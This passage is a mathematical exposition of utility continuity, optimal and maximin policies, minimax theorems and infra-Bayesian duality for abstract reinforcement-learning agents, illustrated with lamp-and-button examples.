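Limits and suprema of sequences of measurable functions are measurable, so almost any utility function we can write down is too. We can construct an exception by reusing the disjoint pieces of [0, 1] that each meet every Borel set of positive length. Suppose the agent always presses R in μ₁, so that each light is a fair coin toss. Treat the lights as the binary digits of a number in [0, 1], and let the utility be 1 if that number lies in one particular piece and 0 otherwise. Every event inside that piece has probability 0 and every event containing it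 has probability 1, so the probabilities of events don't determine the expected utility.

Boundedness also matters, because an unbounded utility can have an infinite expectation. Let the utility be 2^(n+1) if the lamp first lights at step n, and 0 if it never lights. Under "always R" in μ₁, the lamp first lights at step n with probability 2^(−(n+1)), so each n contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and warns that unbounded rewards make it hard even to define an optimal action. On a compact history space, every continuous utility is bounded.

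### The Lipschitz bound for discounted rewards

Let U = (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where each reward rₜ lies in [0, 1] and depends only on the pairs up to and including step t. If two destinies first differ at step n, their rewards agree before step n and differ by at most 1 from then on. So their utilities differ by at most

(1−γ)(γ^n + γ^(n+1) + …) = γ^n,

which is their distance in the metric γ^t. U is therefore 1-Lipschitz. The proof allows rₜ to depend on the whole history so far, such as a reward for each light that follows a dark step. It doesn't allow rₜ to depend on later steps. If r₀ were 1 exactly when the lamp lights at some point, U would not even be continuous.

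Suppose the metric is β^t with β < γ. Then U is continuous but in general not Lipschitz, as we saw with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It still satisfies a weaker bound. Let α = ln γ / ln β, which lies between 0 and 1. Since γ^n = (β^n)^α, the utilities of two destinies at distance d differ by at most d^α, and the expected utilities of two beliefs at KR distance r differ by at most r^α. For β = 0.5 and r = 0.001, this bound is 0.001 when γ is also 0.5, but 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99, where it is almost useless.

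This is a problem for learning theory, which lets γ tend to 1. For any n, two destinies that agree for n steps can differ in utility by γ^n, which tends to 1 as γ does. In any metric for the product topology, destinies that agree for long enough are as close as we like, so no such metric gives all these utilities a common Lipschitz constant. Letting the metric change with γ keeps the constant at 1, but then the distances between beliefs grow, as they did for the lamps with probabilities 0.80 and 0.81.

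Some continuous utilities are not Lipschitz in any metric γ^t. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* considers a quadratic discount, which in our numbering gives step t the weight 1/((t+1)(t+2)). The weights from step n onwards add up to 1/(n+1), which shrinks more slowly than γ^n for any γ < 1. Even so, the first 99 steps determine this utility to within 0.01, compared with 459 steps for geometric discounting with γ = 0.99.

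### Why one environment has a best policy

Suppose A and O are finite, U is continuous and the agent knows the environment μ. Let V(h) be the supremum of the expected utilities that policies can achieve after the history h. Because A is finite, some action after h maximizes the expected value of V at the next history, and this maximum equals V(h). If the agent always chooses such an action, then for every n the expected value of V after n steps equals V at the empty history, which is the optimal value.

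It remains to show that the agent receives this value. After n steps, V differs from the utility of the agent's destiny by at most the range of U over the current cylinder set. By continuity and compactness, this range tends to 0 uniformly as n grows. The agent's expected utility therefore equals the optimal value, and its policy is deterministic. *Proof Section to An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* instead shows that expected loss is continuous on the compact space of policies.

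The proof requires only half of continuity, called *upper semicontinuity*. A utility U is upper semicontinuous if U(h) is at least the upper limit of U(hₙ) whenever destinies hₙ converge to h. V is never more than the supremum of U over the current cylinder set. If U is upper semicontinuous, these suprema decrease to U(h), so monotone convergence gives the agent at least the optimal value. This proof doesn't use compactness of the history space, so it also works for the counter that can show any natural number, provided U is bounded. For losses, which the agent minimizes, the corresponding condition is lower semicontinuity.

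### An agent that waits forever

In Wyeth and Hutter's undiscounted example, an agent that first presses R on its n-th button press gets utility 1 − 1/n, and an agent that never presses R gets 0.

As long as the agent has not pressed R, V is 1, because it could still wait as long as it likes. Pressing R fixes the utility at 1 − 1/n, while pressing L keeps V at 1. The agent from the proof therefore always presses L and gets 0. The utility is lower semicontinuous at "never R" but not upper semicontinuous there, so lower semicontinuity does not guarantee an optimal policy. If we changed the utility of "never R" to 1, the utility would be upper semicontinuous and "always L" would be optimal.

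Discounting also restores the optimum. If we multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, first pressing R at press n has utility γ^(n−1)(1 − 1/n), and waiting one more press increases it only while n is less than 1/√(1−γ). The results are:

| γ | Best press for R | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4th | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 10th or 11th | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 100th or 101st | 0.980 |

As γ approaches 1, the optimal utility approaches 1, but the optimal policies converge to "always L", whose utility is 0. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* finds the same problem with finite lifespans and summarizes it as "immortal agents are lazy". An agent that lives for m steps should act at step m, so in the limit it never acts.

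Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe another way to wait forever. Suppose the agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next. At every step, it prefers to press L now and R next time, for a slightly higher reward. Each step has a best plan, but the agent never presses R because its utility function keeps changing.

Lattimore and Hutter also state an existence theorem that allows rewards without discounting, but its condition is too weak. The condition is that the expected future reward tends to 0 over time under every policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the total reward is at most 1, so the condition holds for every policy, yet no policy is best. The limit has to be uniform over policies, and in this example it isn't, because after any number of presses of L some policy can still expect a reward of almost 1. If the discount weights have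 a finite sum, the limit is automatically uniform.

Without discounting, the environment can still make the expected tail of the sum shrink to zero uniformly over policies. Suppose the bulb burns out for good with probability 0.1 after each step. The expected number of lights from step t onwards is at most 10 × 0.9^t under every policy, so some policy maximizes the expected total number of lights. This total is an unbounded and discontinuous function of the destiny, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimum to exist.

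### Long-run averages and tail events

The average reward over the first n steps may have no limit. In the earlier pattern of lit and dark runs that double in length, it keeps swinging between values near 2/3 and 1/3. We then have to choose the lower or the upper limit as the utility. With unbounded rewards, the lower limit can be −∞ while the upper limit is +∞. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) gives the example of rewards (−1)^n 2^n.

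For the lamp, both limits are measurable but discontinuous at every destiny, like the indicator function of "the lamp lights infinitely often". Where the average converges, it equals the limit of the discounted utilities as γ approaches 1. These utilities are continuous, but they don't converge uniformly.

Average reward also does not distinguish policies that differ greatly in the short run. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that changing finitely many rewards never changes an infinite average. In μ₁, an agent that presses R a million times before switching to L has the same long-run average, 0.8, as one that always presses L, so both policies are optimal.

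#### Infinitely many successes

If every reward is 0 or 1, the upper limit of the reward sequence is 1 exactly when infinitely many rewards are 1. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses this to treat "infinitely many successes" as a special case of maximizing an expected upper limit. Wyeth and Hutter use their delayed-reward example to support their claim about missing optimal policies for tail events. The claim needs another example, because the utility in this one can change when a single early press changes, so it does not describe a tail event. That utility is also discontinuous only at destinies where the agent never presses R.

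*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which no policy is optimal, which we can adapt to a lamp with buttons L and R. Pressing L only prepares the lamp. If the agent presses R after j presses of L in a row, the lamp lights with probability 1 − 2^(−j), and otherwise the bulb breaks forever. The agent maximizes the probability that the lamp lights infinitely often. Suppose it presses L k + i times before its i-th press of R. The probability that the bulb ever breaks is then at most 2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + … = 2^(−k), which is below 0.001 for k = 10. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the optimal value is 1. No policy attains it, because the agent has to press R at some point, and its first press of R breaks the bulb with positive probability.

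An agent with finite memory succeeds with probability 0 here, because it cannot keep making its waits longer. Kiefer and colleagues prove that, in every environment with countably many states, a step counter and one bit of memory suffice to come within any ε of the optimal value for this kind of goal. If there are finitely many states, some optimal policy needs no memory. This result need not hold in universal AI, where environments may depend on the entire history.

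The indicator function of a closed event is upper semicontinuous, so in every environment some policy maximizes the probability of a closed event such as "the lamp never lights". An open event, such as "the lamp lights at some point", may have no best policy. Suppose the agent's first press of R lights the lamp with probability 1 − 1/n if it is the agent's n-th press overall, and the lamp otherwise stays dark forever. Delaying the first press of R always raises the probability that the lamp lights, but the lamp stays dark if the agent never presses R, so no policy is best.

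### Does continuity restrict what an agent can value?

Continuity forces an agent to care about timing. Suppose the agent prefers one light to none but does not care when the light comes. Then all destinies with the same actions and exactly one light have the same utility. As the light moves later, these destinies converge to one with no light, which by continuity must also have that utility. This contradicts the agent's preference for one light over none. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) explores how such conditions on preferences imply impatience, both for the product topology and for a metric based on the largest difference in any one period.

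Wyeth and Hutter's assumption is stronger still, because they also assign utilities to histories that end. They require the utility to be continuous on finite and infinite histories together, so the utility of ending after n steps of a destiny must converge to the utility of the whole destiny as n grows. This rules out an agent that assigns 1 to surviving forever and 0 to any history that ends. Similarly, an agent that wants a bulb never to break would need a continuous substitute, such as 1 − γ^T if the bulb breaks at step T, and 1 if it never breaks. At γ = 0.99, the utility of a break at step 1,000 is only about 0.00004 lower than the utility of the bulb never breaking.

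However, a missing optimum matters little when the agent knows its environment, since for every ε > 0 some policy comes within ε of the optimal value. Giving the infinite future a small weight also does little harm. If the agent's utility gives weight λ to a discontinuous component with values in [0, 1] and weight 1 − λ to a continuous component, a policy that is optimal for the continuous component is within λ of the optimal value for the whole utility.

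Computation gives another reason to assume continuity. Suppose a program reads a destiny pair by pair and outputs its utility to any required accuracy. Each output comes after finitely many pairs, so all destinies that share those pairs have nearly the same utility. The utility function is therefore continuous. As Yang and colleagues explain, a program can also compute how many steps a given accuracy requires.

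They use this finite horizon to prove that continuous utilities are *PAC-learnable* (probably approximately correct). If an agent can restart an unknown environment with finitely many states while it gathers data, it can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples needed depends only on the utility, the required accuracy and confidence, and the numbers of states and actions. This number can still grow without bound as γ approaches 1. Determining the discounted utility to within 0.01 takes about 46,000 steps at γ = 0.9999.

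The same three researchers had shown in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that no goal in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, is learnable in this sense if it requires an infinite horizon. For example, suppose an agent wants a lamp never to light. One button never lights it, and the other lights it with a small unknown probability p on each press. With far fewer than 1/p samples, the agent has probably not seen the lamp light, so it has to guess which button is safe. The safe button gives utility 1 and the other gives 0. A best policy exists because the event that the lamp never lights is closed, but no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to find that policy for every p. With a fixed discount factor, the choice hardly matters when p is small enough.

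Predicting the infinite future is hard for a Bayesian agent. Ebtekar and Cohen report that, under a universal prior, the agent's confidence that all future rewards will be nonnegative can grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent typically becomes confident about the near future much earlier.

These results give good reasons to build agents with continuous utilities, but they don't show that nobody values the infinite future for its own sake. Continuity is a substantive assumption about values, though it is often harmless when choosing a policy in a known environment. It is less harmless for an agent with a credal set, because closing the set can remove the agent's certainty that the lamp will light, and no nearly optimal policy can make up for that.

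## Maximin choice and minimax theorems

Compactness and continuity guarantee that some policy has the highest worst-case expected utility, as the maximin rule requires. The agent might still do better if it could learn the environment before choosing its policy. Minimax theorems, which also require convexity, give conditions under which it would not.

### Why a maximin policy exists

Let Λ be the crisp causal law of a set E of environments, and let W(π) be the lowest expected utility over all distributions in Λ(π). A maximin policy maximizes W. Gelb proves that one exists when A and O are finite and the loss is continuous. The proof, restated with a continuous utility U in place of the loss, has three steps.

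First, some belief in Λ(π) attains the minimum W(π), because U is continuous and credal sets on this history space are compact. They are compact because they are closed and the sets A and O are finite.

We next show that W is continuous. Suppose policies πₙ converge to π, and let m be a worst belief in Λ(π). Since Λ is continuous, there are beliefs mₙ in Λ(πₙ) that converge to m. The expected utility under mₙ is at least W(πₙ) and converges to W(π), so the upper limit of W(πₙ) is at most W(π). For the opposite bound, let mₙ instead be a worst belief in Λ(πₙ), and take a subsequence along which W(πₙ) tends to its lower limit. By compactness, a further subsequence of these beliefs converges to some m′, which lies in Λ(π) because Λ is continuous and Λ(π) is closed. The expected utility under m′ equals the lower limit of W(πₙ), and it is at least W(π) because m′ is in Λ(π).

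Finally, the space of policies is compact, so W attains its maximum. Gelb uses this maximum as the benchmark for a policy's regret. The proof also covers a prior over causal laws, because the average of the functions W under the prior is still continuous.

Half of the continuity argument is enough to prove that a maximin policy exists. W(π) is the infimum, over the environments in E, of the expected utility of π. If W(π) is below c, then π has expected utility below c in some environment, and by continuity so do all policies close enough to π. W is therefore upper semicontinuous, which is enough for a maximum on a compact space. This argument doesn't require closed credal sets, a worst environment or a continuous Λ. For example, suppose R lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and L with a fixed probability above 0.3 and at most 0.9. There is no worst environment, but "always R" is still a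 maximin policy.

The shorter argument also applies to the counter that can show any natural number. There, W was 1 − γ for each policy πₙ but 1 for their limit, "always L". Upper semicontinuity allows W to jump upward at a limit, and "always L" is a maximin policy.

Full continuity matters when an agent can only approximate the best policy. In the counter example, the policies πₙ converge to "always L", but their guarantee never rises. When A and O are finite and U is the discounted lamp utility, a policy that agrees with a maximin policy for the first n steps guarantees at least the optimum minus γ^n.

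The remaining assumptions are a compact policy space and an upper semicontinuous utility. The heater with no highest setting and the agent that waits forever show that we can't drop either assumption.

### Choosing before or after the opponent

Let f(π, μ) be the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. To describe the worst case, we imagine an opponent who chooses μ after seeing π. The best the agent can guarantee is then the *maximin value*, the supremum over π of the infimum over μ of f(π, μ). If the opponent chooses first and the agent learns μ, the result is the *exchanged value*, the infimum over μ of the supremum over π. The exchanged value is never lower than the maximin value, because an agent that knows μ can still use the policy it would have chosen without knowing μ.

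Suppose R lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and L with a probability p between 0.3 and 0.9 inclusive. Both values are then 0.5. "Always R" and the environment with p = 0.3 form a *saddle point*, which *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) defines by two inequalities. They mean that the agent can't gain by changing only its policy, and the opponent can't lower the agent's utility by changing only the environment.

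The game of matching pennies has no saddle point if the agent can't randomise. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons, L or R, once. It earns 1 if it presses L and the lamp lights, or R and the lamp stays dark, and 0 otherwise. The agent knows that the buttons do not affect the lamp but knows nothing about the probability q that the lamp lights. L earns 0 if q = 0, and R earns 0 if q = 1, so no deterministic policy guarantees more than 0. An agent that knew q could earn the larger of q and 1 − q on average, which is smallest, at 1/2, when q = 1/2, so the exchanged value is 1/2.

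The table shows how the two values depend on which policies and environments we allow.

| Policies | Possible values of q | Maximin value | Exchanged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L or R | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Any mixture of L and R | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any mixture of L and R | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Mixing environments lowers the exchanged value. It does not change the maximin value, because a policy does at least as well in a mixture as in the mixture's worst component. Mixing policies raises the maximin value without changing the exchanged value, because an agent that knows q has a deterministic best response. The two values are equal only when both sets are convex.

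The example also depends on the lamp not reacting to the press. If it could stay dark after L and light after R, both values would be 0, with or without randomisation.

### The theorems of von Neumann and Sion

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are equal when each side has finitely many options and can choose any probability distribution over them. The last row of the table is an example.

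Sion's theorem of 1958 covers infinite sets. The agent chooses x from a convex set X and the opponent chooses y from a convex set Y, where both sets lie in topological vector spaces. A function is *quasi-convex* if, for every number c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set, and *quasi-concave* if the same holds for the points where it is at least c. Suppose f is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in x for each y, and lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in y for each x. If X or Y is compact, the maximin value equals the exchanged value.

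*Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states the version of the minimax theorem in which only the minimizing side has to be compact, and adds that both sides have optimal choices if both are compact. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) applies Sion's theorem to a game in which one player chooses a bet from a convex set that need not be compact, and the other chooses a probability distribution on a compact space. The set of distributions is compact by Prokhorov's theorem, and Sion's theorem requires only one side to be compact.

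The proof is easier to follow when f is affine in both x and y and continuous in y, and Y is compact. Let v be the maximin value. For each policy x, consider the closed set of environments y with f(x, y) ≤ v. If some y belongs to all of these sets, then the minimax value is also v. Since Y is compact, such a y exists if every finite collection of these sets has a common point.

For any policies x₁, …, x_k, each environment y gives a list of k payoffs, and these lists form a compact convex set. If every list had an entry above v, a hyperplane would strictly separate this set from the set of all k-entry lists with no entry above v. The hyperplane would give nonnegative weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the payoffs exceeds v by at least some fixed positive amount in every environment. But this average is the payoff of a mixture of x₁, …, x_k, which belongs to X because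 X is convex. That mixture would guarantee more than v, which contradicts the definition of v.

The convexity of Y gives the hyperplane, the convexity of X gives the mixed policy, and the compactness of Y extends the result from finitely many policies to all of them. The argument uses no topology on X. Sion's full theorem needs a different argument for the finite case, because sums of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex.

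*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) proves a minimax theorem in finite dimensions without using hyperplanes. The proof minimizes a suitable continuous function on X × Y and shows that the minimum is 0, so the minimizing pair is a saddle point. It requires both sets to be compact and have positive volume, so it doesn't carry over directly to infinite histories, where an environment has infinitely many parameters.

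### What is convex on the history space

We mix environments by averaging their environment parts, which makes expected utility affine in the environment part. If A and O are finite, the environment parts form a compact set, and if U is also continuous, expected utility is continuous on that set. The closed convex hull of E under this mixing then meets Sion's conditions for the opponent's side.

Averaging one-step probabilities doesn't work as well. For example, if the utility is 1 when exactly one of the first two steps is lit, "always L" has expected utility 2p(1−p) when each step is lit with fixed probability p. This is at most 0.32 when p is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, and larger in between, so it is not quasi-convex in p.

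The set of deterministic policies is not convex, since no deterministic policy lies halfway between "always L" and "always R". The set of probability distributions over deterministic policies is convex and compact, and expected utility is affine on it. The equal mixture of "always L" and "always R" tosses a coin once and repeats the first press forever. It therefore never presses L and then R, whereas a policy that tosses a coin at every step does so in its first two steps with probability 1/4.

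Sion's theorem therefore applies to every nonempty set E of environments if A and O are finite, the utility is continuous, the agent can randomise, and we replace E by its closed convex hull. The set of randomised policies and the hull are both compact, so each contains an optimal choice.

### Naming the larger number

Suppose the agent and the opponent each name a natural number without seeing the other's, and the agent earns 1 if its number is larger and 0 otherwise. Both may randomise. For any distribution the agent uses and any ε > 0, there is a number N that the agent's number exceeds with probability less than ε. An opponent who names N keeps the agent's expected utility below ε, so the maximin value is 0. But if the opponent's distribution is fixed first, the agent can name a number large enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the minimax value is 1.

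Both sets of distributions are convex and the payoff is affine, so the minimax theorem lacks only compactness. Making one set compact makes the two values equal, but their common value depends on how we do it. If we cap the opponent's numbers at 100, the agent names 101 and both values are 1. If we add ∞ to the opponent's options, the opponent names ∞ and both values are 0. If both sides can name ∞, both values equal whatever utility between 0 and 1 we assign to a tie at ∞.

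### The least favourable prior

Suppose both sides have optimal choices and the maximin and minimax values both equal v. The opponent's optimal choice is a mixture of environments, which we can read as a prior. It is called the *least favourable prior* because a Bayesian's best expected utility is lowest under it. The maximin policy has expected utility at least v in every environment, and therefore under this prior. No policy has expected utility above v under this prior, so the maximin policy is a Bayesian best response to it.

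Consider an agent that makes two button presses, wants as many lights as possible, and knows only that the environment is μ₁ or μ₂. A Bayesian agent with equal prior weights on the two expects 0.65 lights from the first press. If it then presses the same button after a light and switches buttons after a dark step, it expects 0.695 lights from the second press. The total, 1.345, is the highest expected number of lights under this prior. If the agent chooses the first button by tossing a fair coin and then follows the same rule, it expects 1.345 lights in both μ₁ and μ₂. This policy is therefore maximin, and the equal prior is least favourable. Without randomisation, the best guarantee is 1.3 expected lights, which the agent gets by pressing each button once.

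The maximin policy is not the only optimal policy under the equal prior. An agent that starts with L and then follows the repeat-or-switch rule also expects 1.345 under that prior, but only 1.15 in μ₂. A Bayesian with the equal prior therefore has no reason to prefer the coin toss, even though only the coin toss provides the maximin guarantee.

The least favourable prior also changes with the utility. For a single press, its weight on μ₁ is 1/2 if every light is worth 1. If a light after R is worth only 0.8, the weight falls to about 0.26. The evidence about the lamp is the same in both cases, so it would be a mistake to treat this prior as the agent's actual belief. It replaces the set of environments only in the decision problem it was computed for.

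### Environments that depend on the policy

A predictor might respond to an agent's policy, not just its actions. Suppose the agent presses L with probability p and R otherwise, and a predictor runs a copy of the agent that randomizes independently. Under one rule, a lamp lights only if both press L, which has probability p². Under another, it lights only if both press R, which has probability (1−p)². If the agent wants the lamp to light but doesn't know which rule applies, its maximin choice is p = 1/2, which lights the lamp with probability 1/4 under either rule.

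Now let the opponent first choose a mixture, with weight w on the rule that requires L. The agent's expected utility is wp² + (1−w)(1−p)², which is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. Its maximum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which the opponent minimizes by choosing w = 1/2, so the exchanged value is 1/2. The exchange fails even though both sets are convex and compact, because the payoff is not quasi-concave in p. At w = 1/2, pressing either button with certainty gives an expected utility of 1/2, but tossing a fair coin to choose gives only 1/4. If the copy shared the agent's coin toss, the payoffs would be p and 1 − p, and both values would be 1/2.

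Kosoy and Appel represent policy-dependent problems using ordinary environments and an imagined outcome called Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward. For each deterministic policy, they construct an environment that behaves as if the agent follows that policy and sends the agent to Nirvana if it deviates. The worst case for a policy is then an environment that predicts it correctly, as the original problem requires.

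Exchanging the order would defeat the purpose of this construction, because an agent that knew which policy the environment assumed could deviate from it and collect infinite reward. Randomising would cause the same problem. For example, an agent that tosses a coin for its first press deviates from every deterministic policy with positive probability, so its expected reward would be infinite in every environment.

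### Minimax arguments in regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy use Sion's theorem in their finite-horizon regret bounds. Their models assign a credal set of observations to each action. In each round, the agent has an estimate of how observations depend on actions and chooses a distribution over actions. That distribution should either earn nearly as much as any plausible model guarantees or produce data that help to rule out false models. A *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well the agent can do both. In one version, the agent chooses its distribution to minimize the largest value, over all models M, of

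(best guarantee under M) − (expected reward under the estimate) − c × (expected squared distance from the estimate to M).

The distance is to the nearest distribution that M allows, and c is a positive weight on information. An upper bound on the coefficient helps bound the regret.

For robust linear bandits, where a finite vector of parameters specifies each model, Appel and Kosoy replace the single model M with a probability distribution over models. The expression is then affine in both arguments, so Sion's theorem lets them fix the distribution over models first. The agent can respond by drawing a model from this distribution and taking the action with the best guarantee under that model. They can bound the coefficient for this response without finding one distribution over actions that works against every model. The distribution over models acts as a least favourable prior, although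 each model still has its own credal sets.

The proof cites the compactness of both the hypothesis class and the action space. Since there are finitely many actions, the distributions over them form a compact convex set, and the hyperplane argument needs no topology on the hypothesis class. The exchange therefore doesn't require a compact hypothesis class, as long as we write a supremum over models instead of a maximum.

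Appel and Kosoy also use Sion's theorem to relate this coefficient to a version that limits the average squared distance instead of penalising it. They exchange a maximum over weighted collections of models with a minimum over c. Because c can be arbitrarily large, they assume that the hypothesis class is compact. Without that assumption, one side of the equation is still at most the other, which is enough for an upper bound on regret. They note this when they bound the coefficient for episodic robust Markov decision processes, where an "action" is a policy for a whole episode.

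For that problem, they show that a single policy can replace a distribution over policies. This policy must be nearly optimal in a calculation that includes exploration bonuses, but the bonuses depend on how often the policy itself visits each state. They obtain it from *Kakutani's fixed-point theorem*. By this theorem, if a map sends each point of a nonempty compact convex set in Euclidean space to a nonempty convex subset of that set, and the map's graph is closed, then some point belongs to its own image.

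The expected reward after an action can jump as the probability of that action reaches 0, which could prevent the graph from being closed. Appel and Kosoy therefore require every action to have at least a small positive probability, and then make the resulting error as small as they like. They also assume that the estimated distribution of what happens in an episode changes continuously with the policy, and prove that their own estimator has this property.

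## Sets of measures as concave expectation functionals

A maximin agent uses its set of beliefs only to find worst-case expected utilities. If two sets give every utility function the same worst-case expectation, the agent acts the same way with either. We can therefore describe an infradistribution either as a set or as the function that maps each utility function to its worst-case expectation. On compact spaces the two descriptions are equivalent. Kosoy and Appel's proof extending this result to other spaces contained an error, which Appel later repaired.

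### A-measures and redundant members

An a-measure (m, b) combines a nonnegative measure m with a secured utility b ≥ 0. Its expectation for a utility f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game ends at once with utility 0.6 or continues, and that a lamp lights with probability 0.8 if the game continues. Then m assigns 0.4 to "lit" and 0.1 to "dark", and b is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If f is 1 for "lit" and 0 for "dark", the expectation is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

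For a set B of such pairs, the worst-case expectation h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in B. We can add many pairs to B without changing h. Adding limits of pairs in B has no effect, because m(f) + b is weakly continuous in (m, b) when f is continuous. Adding mixtures has no effect either, because the expectation of a mixture is never below the lowest expectation of its components. Finally, we can add the sum of any member of B and a pair whose expectation is never negative. Adding these sums is called *upper completion*.

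The set of pairs with this property depends on the allowed utilities. In the posts of August 2020, utilities had values in [0, 1]. A pair (m, b) with a signed measure m then has a nonnegative expectation for every continuous utility exactly when b is at least the mass of m's negative part. The worst utilities are close to 1 where m is negative and close to 0 where it is positive. Kosoy and Appel call pairs that meet this condition *sa-measures*. They write the condition as b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0 because their m⁻ is a negative measure.

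For example, let B contain only the belief that "lit" and "dark" each have probability 0.5, with b = 0. Adding the sa-measure that gives "lit" −0.2, "dark" 0 and b = 0.2 produces the a-measure (0.3, 0.5) with b = 0.2. If "lit" has utility u and "dark" has utility v, the expectation rises by 0.2(1 − u), which is never negative when u is at most 1. The new a-measure is redundant, but we can't obtain it by adding another a-measure to the old one. The theory therefore needed signed measures, even though the minimal members of an infradistribution (those that upper completion could not have added) had to be a-measures.

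In December 2020, Kosoy and Appel allowed utilities to be any bounded continuous functions. With u = 2 and v = 0, the old expectation is 1 and the new one is 0.8, so the new a-measure is no longer redundant. In general, m(f) + b is nonnegative for every bounded continuous f only if m is zero and b is nonnegative, so upper completion only raises b, and signed measures are unnecessary. One drawback is that the normalisation h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 becomes somewhat arbitrary. When utilities lie in [0, 1], 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible utilities, but otherwise the constant 1 has no special role.

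### The duality and its one-dimensional picture

Suppose the space X has only one point. A utility is then a number c, and an a-measure (λ, b) is the line λc + b, with nonnegative slope and intercept. A set of a-measures is a family of such lines, and h is their lower envelope, the curve that follows whichever line is lowest at each c. This curve is concave and never decreases. Conversely, every such curve with h(0) ≥ 0 is the lower envelope of the lines that lie on or above it.

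For example, let h(c) be the smaller of 2c and 1. This curve rises with slope 2 until c = 1/2 and is flat afterwards. The lowest lines above it pass through its corner, with slope λ between 0 and 2 and intercept 1 − λ/2. The minimal a-measures are therefore the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1), and upper completion adds everything above the segment. If we knew the curve only for c between 0 and 1, we would also have to include falling lines that lie above it there, such as 2 − c. These lines are the sa-measures with a negative measure part.

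On any compact metric space X, the nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete sets of a-measures whose measures have bounded mass correspond one-to-one to the real functions h on C(X) that are concave, monotone and Lipschitz, with h(0) ≥ 0. *Monotone* means that raising a utility never lowers its expectation. An infradistribution also satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence *Legendre–Fenchel duality*, because the smallest b that can accompany a measure m is the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all f, a form of the Legendre–Fenchel transform.

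Recovering a set from h starts with the region on or below the graph of h in the space of pairs (f, t). This region is convex because h is concave, and closed because h is continuous. If t₀ > h(f₀), the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane that strictly separates (f₀, t₀) from the region. The region contains points directly below (f₀, t₀), so the hyperplane can't be vertical and must be the graph of a function φ(f) + b, where φ is linear and continuous. This function is at least h everywhere and less than t₀ at f₀.

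If φ(g) were negative for some g ≥ 0, then φ(ng) + b would tend to −∞ as n grows, while h(ng) ≥ h(0) for every n. So φ is nonnegative on nonnegative functions, and by the Riesz–Markov theorem it is integration against a measure m. Since b ≥ h(0), the pair (m, b) is an a-measure. Because t₀ can be arbitrarily close to h(f₀), h(f₀) is the infimum of m(f₀) + b over all a-measures that lie above h.

To prove uniqueness, we use a hyperplane to separate the set from an a-measure outside it. The continuous linear functionals on pairs (m, b) have the form m(f) + sb, and s must be nonnegative because the set is upper complete. If s is 0, we can tilt the hyperplane slightly to make s positive, since b is never negative. Dividing by s gives a utility for which the outside a-measure has a lower expectation than every member of the set. Adding this a-measure to the set would therefore change h.

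The duality also translates special kinds of sets into equations for h:

| Every minimal a-measure has | Equivalent condition on h |
|---|---|
| b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f) for a ≥ 0 |
| mass 1 | h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c |
| mass 1 and b = 0 (a credal set) | both of the above |
| mass at most 1 | Lipschitz constant at most 1 |
| mass + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 |

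An ordinary probability distribution gives a linear h. For an infradistribution, h need only be concave, so many definitions from probability theory carry over once we state them in terms of expectations.

### A functional that comes from no set of measures

Let X be the set of natural numbers, such as the possible first readings of the counter, and let h(f) be the lower limit of f(n) as n grows. This h is concave, monotone and normalised, has Lipschitz constant 1, and satisfies the two equations for credal sets. If the duality held on this space under the same conditions, h would be the worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

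The lower limit h is not the worst case over any set of a-measures. Let fₙ be 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 afterwards. The lower limit of each fₙ is 1, so every a-measure (m, b) in the set would satisfy m(fₙ) + b ≥ 1. But m(fₙ) is the mass that m gives to the numbers above n, which tends to 0 because m is countably additive. So b would be at least 1 for every a-measure in the set, and h(0) would be at least 1, when in fact it is 0. Repeating the argument with cfₙ for arbitrarily large c shows that b would have to exceed every number, so no a-measure lies above h.

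An agent with this h acts as if the reading were certain to exceed every number. The hyperplane proof still produces a linear functional φ, but X is not compact, so φ need not be integration against a countably additive measure. A Banach limit, for example, is a linear functional that no countably additive measure represents.

Appel published a repair in April 2022, in a post listed as *Infra-Topology* on the contents page of the sequence *Infra-Bayesianism*. That page lists separate proof posts for several other parts of the sequence but none for this one. Appel wrote that the proofs run to 115 pages and are available on request. A dated list of posts about *Infra-Bayesianism* up to December 2025 includes no later post with the proofs, but the list is incomplete and also omits *Infra-Topology*. Some of the results have short proofs, at least in special cases.

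### Continuity along decreasing functions

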